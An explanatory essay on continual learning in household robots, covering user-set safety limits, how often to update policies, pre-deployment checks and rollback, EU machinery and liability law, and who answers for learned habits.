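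A user may also have a good reason to accept more risk. For example, a woman with weak arms may need the robot to hold a cup 10 centimetres from her mouth. If a nervous guest once taught the robot to keep cups 60 centimetres from everybody, applying the strictest version of the rule would leave her without a drink. Too much caution also does harm here, especially if she tries to reach the cup and falls. The guest's restriction should apply only to the guest. If even the engineers' limit prevents the robot from helping her, she has a strong claim to a different one, because she bears most of the risk and understands what she gains. But changing the limit should be an explicit decision that applies only to her, and the robot should not infer it from high ratings or a lack of complaints.

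The hardest objection is that a limit that reduces one danger can increase another. If Maria and a toddler stand 1.8 metres apart, a robot that passes midway between them is 0.9 metres from each. If Maria teaches it to stay 1.3 metres from her, it will pass half a metre from the child. Slowing down can also add danger when the robot carries hot oil, because people are near the pan for longer. Carrying it along a two-metre counter where people are standing takes 2.5 seconds at 0.8 metres per second and 10 seconds at 0.2 metres per second. Two restrictions together may leave no permitted movement, and the robot could stop with the pan above someone's arm.

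Cautious movements can also make people feel less safe. In a pilot study with ten people, reported in *Look Further* (2026), participants felt less safe when a robot in a corridor swerved abruptly to avoid a person 2 or 4 metres away. The researchers had it start moving aside at 8 metres instead.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that a wider margin can make a safe controller unsafe. In their example, a quantity must stay above zero, and under the original controller it always rises. But the robot's model has the effect of its commands backwards. When the researchers add a safety margin large enough to cover the model's measured error, the filter pushes harder in the direction the model marks as safe, and the quantity falls below zero in every run. The example is artificial, but it applies to the tighten-only rule because a tighter margin is also a change of policy. *Distributed Interactive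 Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that updating safety margins may invalidate the guarantee behind them.

The rule is therefore safest for a limit on a single quantity where less is clearly safer, such as the gripper's force against a person's skin. A new minimum distance or maximum speed changes where the robot goes and how long it stays there, so it needs testing even when the person who asked for it only wanted more caution.

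## Whether a robot should keep learning, and who approves the changes

If even a cautious change needs testing, the safest course might be to stop a robot from learning once it leaves the factory. The manufacturer would test one version, then change it only by testing and releasing updates. The opposite view is that a robot should keep learning for as long as it is in use, because homes and people will change after the tests.

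### Two ways to become unsafe

The main argument for freezing is that a test result describes only the version that was tested. Engineers can study a fixed policy at length, list the ways it fails and measure how often it fails. They also keep gathering evidence about it after delivery. If 10,000 kitchens run the same version and each robot passes people 20 times a day, the manufacturer has records of 73 million passes after a year. If none ended in a collision, it could say with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 1 in 24 million per pass. Ten thousand robots that had each learned something different would have no such common record. Freezing also prevents the kind of damage that occurred when training on harmless data weakened language models' refusals.

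Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue instead for continued learning in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They say a fixed policy falls behind because the world changes by itself, the system's own actions change it further, people's goals shift, and situations arise that training didn't cover. In the kitchen, the gripper's joints loosen, and the family learns to walk around a robot that always takes the same route. Maria has a hip operation and wants her cups handed to her lower down. A guest brings a guide dog. In the paper's own simulation, a fixed policy for controlling a pendulum failed as friction built up in the joint, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

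They also argue that freezing a policy does not make it safe, because a fixed policy either gets worse in unsafe ways or needs people to retrain it, which has its own risks. But their commercial evidence comes from software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of release and data collection in two hours or less. The taxi company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from each match, and earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue. A bad suggestion delays a programmer by a moment and a bad match delays a passenger by a few minutes, so neither company had to worry much about a single error.

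Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner gets only sporadic feedback in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns. This limit matters a great deal for the kitchen robot, because a family's ratings are poor evidence of rare dangers, even though Maria's corrections are a good guide to where she wants her cup. The argument for constant learning is therefore much stronger for her tastes than for the robot's safety.

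### How often to change the robot

Both sides accept updates, so they disagree less than it seems. Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning, but they think the learning system, not people, should decide when and how it happens.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that each week without an update adds $g$ near misses to the weekly total, because the policy is getting out of date. With an update every $T$ weeks, that averages $gT/2$ a week. Suppose also that an update is harmful with probability $q$, that a check catches a share $s$ of the harmful ones, and that each one it misses causes $L$ near misses before somebody reverses it. The average number of near misses a week is then

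$$\frac{gT}{2} + \frac{q(1-s)L}{T}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when } T = \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-s)L}{g}}.$$

With invented starting values of $g = 0.01$, $q = 5\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $L = 50$, the best interval is ten weeks. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks |
| Conditions change four times as fast | 5 weeks |
| The check catches 95% of harmful updates | 5 weeks |
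| A harmful update causes 200 near misses | 20 weeks |

A robot should therefore be updated often if homes change quickly and checks are good, but hardly at all if homes change slowly and checks are poor.

Higher stakes alone do not change how often a robot should be updated. If every near miss becomes ten times as serious, an outdated policy and a bad update both do ten times as much harm, so the best interval between updates stays the same. Rachman and colleagues point out that mistakes which are costly in a factory could be deadly in a hospital. Such stakes make a better check more valuable, but they favour freezing the policy only if a new version's errors tend to be worse than an old one's. That is plausible in a home, where people have learned to expect the old version's habits.

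In the model, every update is equally risky. Small, frequent updates may each be less likely to do harm, which would favor constant learning, but they are also harder to check, as the knife example showed. Real values for a household robot would have to come from long trials.

### One update, from correction to reversal

There is a middle course, in which the robot can propose an update but cannot use it until it has passed a check. Nguyen and colleagues express this as a condition on each new version:

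$$s_{\tau+1} \in C(s_\tau).$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the robot's present make-up and $C(s_\tau)$ is the *admissible region*, the set of versions it may change into. Checking whether a proposed change is admissible would mean first limiting its size, then trying it in a simulator, and then confirming that no protected safety skill has got worse and that the change is what people intended. Throughout, people could pause the learning, restore an earlier version or lock critical parts of the robot.

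Suppose Maria now spends most of the day in a chair, and pulls the robot's arm down during 30 handovers in two weeks. The robot trains a copy of its policy on these corrections and keeps using the old version. The copy hands over cups 25 centimetres lower. If the limit is 10 centimetres per update, the software rejects this copy and trains another that changes less. The limit is useful because a smaller change is easier to reverse and gives people less to get used to.

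The modest copy then goes through simulated tests of every behavior the robot must keep, including its braking and the distance it keeps while carrying a knife. If each pass lasts ten seconds, 100 simulated kitchens running at normal speed can complete the 30,000 clean passes in 50 minutes, rather than the four years they would take in one real kitchen. In these tests, the lower path takes the gripper past at the height of a toddler's head, so the update fails under the engineers' rules, although Maria would like it. A third version passes, using the lower path only when Maria is seated and nobody else is near.

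Nguyen and colleagues found that existing humanoids don't enforce *monotonicity*, their term for the requirement that protected skills never get worse. Engineers who add it should compare each proposed update with the version they first approved, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed.

The robot then tells Maria what would change and asks whether she wants the change. She can decide matters of taste, but the manufacturer has to approve any risk to other people, either through an engineer or through rules that engineers wrote in advance.

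For the first two weeks, the robot uses the new version only for cold drinks, which gives 280 handovers at 20 a day. Even if all of them go well, they show with 95% confidence only that the risk of an accident is below about 1% per handover. The trial is more useful as a test of the simulator. The robot can compare the distance and force it measures at each handover with the simulator's predictions, and 280 comparisons are enough to reveal a large mismatch.

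If the robot breaks a protected limit, or its safety filter has to correct it much more often than before, it returns to the old version. It has to restore its stored preferences as well as the network's weights. Even a complete reversal doesn't change Maria's new habit of reaching low, though, and the old version will bring hot tea in at the old height. The robot should therefore go back to cold drinks for a few days after a reversal too.

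To judge a robot over many updates, Nguyen and colleagues propose the *safety-regression rate*:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau \le T} \mathbb{1}[s_\tau \notin C(s_\tau)].$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of versions, and the rate is the share of them that failed the safety conditions. If two of a year's 52 weekly versions failed, the rate is 3.8%. A version that ran for an hour counts as much as one that ran all week, so an engineer would also want to know how long each failed version was in use. The rate can also be misleading if the same simulator is used both to approve updates and to count failures later. Every approved version would pass again, so the rate would be zero however dangerous the robot was. Engineers should therefore count failures using measurements from real kitchens.

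### What a simulated test can miss

The simulator in such a check may be a learned model, trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. Its predictions are likely to be worst in situations missing from the recordings, and an update can create those situations. If an update makes the robot hold its gripper lower, Maria may lean out of her chair to reach her cup, but the simulator will still show her taking it the way she did last month. A simulator that doesn't represent heat also can't reveal a scald, however many handovers it runs.

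The robot's body also changes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an outdated model of the body can undermine every other safety check, because the simulator tests new behaviour on the robot as it used to be. If worn brakes need 0.4 metres to stop the robot but the simulator assumes 0.28, the real robot will stop 12 centimetres closer to a person than it did in simulation.

Two updates can also each pass testing on their own but be dangerous together. Handing objects over at a lower height may be safe at the old speed, and a faster approach may be safe at the old height, but together they can send a fast gripper past a child's face. The tests therefore have to cover the whole robot as it will run, including any other pending updates.

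Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing smaller updates when the simulator's predictions are less certain. After someone replaces the gripper, for instance, the robot would make only small corrections to its grasp until it had more experience with the new hand. This helps when the simulator's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions, but if its predictions are wrong and its uncertainty is low, the method would still allow a large and dangerous update.

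### A different version in every kitchen

Personalisation requires much more of this checking. If 10,000 robots share one policy and the manufacturer updates it weekly, engineers have 52 updates a year to examine. If each robot learns its own policy, also updated weekly, they have 520,000. At an hour each, that would occupy about 300 engineers full-time, so a program would have to do nearly all the checking.

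Automated checks miss some problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite ShieldAgent, which checks the behaviour of other software agents against written rules and detected 90.1% of violations. If a check on robot updates did equally well and one update in 20 were harmful, about 2,600 harmful personal updates would get through each year, each affecting one kitchen. With a shared policy, one would get through roughly every four years, but it would reach all 10,000 kitchens at once. The average number of kitchens affected per year is the same, but with a shared policy engineers could examine each update by hand, and everyone else could be warned after the first accident.

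A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by letting feedback change only a few settings, within ranges tested in advance. Three settings with five values each give 125 combinations, which engineers could test before selling the robot. Ten such settings give almost 10 million, so this works only if personalisation stays simple. Nguyen and colleagues also note that changes stored outside the network's main weights, such as in a small add-on module or a reward written as code, are easier to inspect and undo. Maria's robot could use the lower handover she wants, within a tested range, without needing a new policy.

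### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for machinery, comes close to this middle course. It applies from 20 January 2027 and allows machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling one, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from how the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules if that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Under these rules, feedback could change Maria's preferred distance but not the half-metre minimum.

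According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess the parts of a machine that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. A kitchen robot that learned its own safety filter would need this assessment. A learned policy behind a fixed filter would not need it merely because it learns, so manufacturers have a reason to keep learning out of the filter. It is less clear how the rule applies to a robot without a filter, whose policy alone must keep people safe.

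The regulation may not cover robots in family kitchens. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already apply to them, and it doesn't specify whether a robot that clears tables is such an appliance. A robot designed for care homes could therefore face stricter rules than a similar one designed for families, even though families have less training than care home staff and are more likely to include toddlers.

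Industry groups asked to postpone the outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after official guidance on the subject was complete. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the request. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) sought to postpone other duties under the law, including the duty to log new versions of safety software, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The official guide was also unfinished in April, when its drafters were still working on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*.

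In July 2026, the European Union amended the law but kept the January date and the outside assessment. The larger change was that the detailed duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover matters such as monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which are especially important for a robot that keeps changing. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For other high-risk systems, the Act's duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

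### Standards and changes approved in advance

Laws of this kind set goals, and technical standards explain how to meet them, but the standards for AI in machinery are not ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until they are, manufacturers who want to avoid liability must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

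The robot safety standard ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installations but excludes consumer products. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. Many humanoids fall over if someone cuts the power, so an ordinary emergency stop can be dangerous. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Sárosi found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. According to Nguyen and colleagues, robot standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed before certification, and give no clear way to recertify a machine as its behaviour changes.

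American law offers a possible model. A manufacturer of medical devices can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This option is open to a robot's manufacturer only if the robot is a medical device, as many rehabilitation robots are. A similar plan for the kitchen robot could specify the permitted range of handover heights, the tests to run in simulation and when to reverse a change. The regulator would then approve the plan rather than each change.

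### Who answers for a learned habit

Suppose Maria's brother praises quick handovers for months, and the robot then hands a guest hot tea too fast and scalds her. His ratings helped cause the injury. Nguyen and colleagues consider it unclear whether responsibility for such harm should fall on the manufacturer, the operator or the learning mechanism. The mechanism can't literally bear responsibility, since it can't pay for the guest's treatment, but someone designed it and someone chose to let it run.

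The manufacturer is usually the most responsible. It decided that ratings could change the speed of a handover, it set the limits, and it could see accidents across thousands of homes. The brother knew only that he liked getting his tea sooner. He would be more responsible if he had disabled the filter or deliberately taught the robot to frighten someone.

Under the machinery regulation, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt, but care homes are not. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it requires new protective measures. Staff who teach a robot through its normal feedback controls are using it as the manufacturer intended, so the law would probably not treat them as its manufacturer.

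Compensation is a separate matter from these safety duties. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer also can't escape liability just because the defect arose after the sale, if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. The scalded guest could therefore have a claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but she would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her.

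Proving this could be hard if the habit developed slowly. The machinery regulation requires records of a self-evolving machine's safety-related decisions to be kept for only one year, for the stated purpose of showing the authorities that the machine meets the rules. Logs of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years, but a file of preferred speeds may not count as safety software. If the handovers sped up over two years, the manufacturer could lawfully have deleted the first year's decision records, and a court order to disclose evidence could not recover them.
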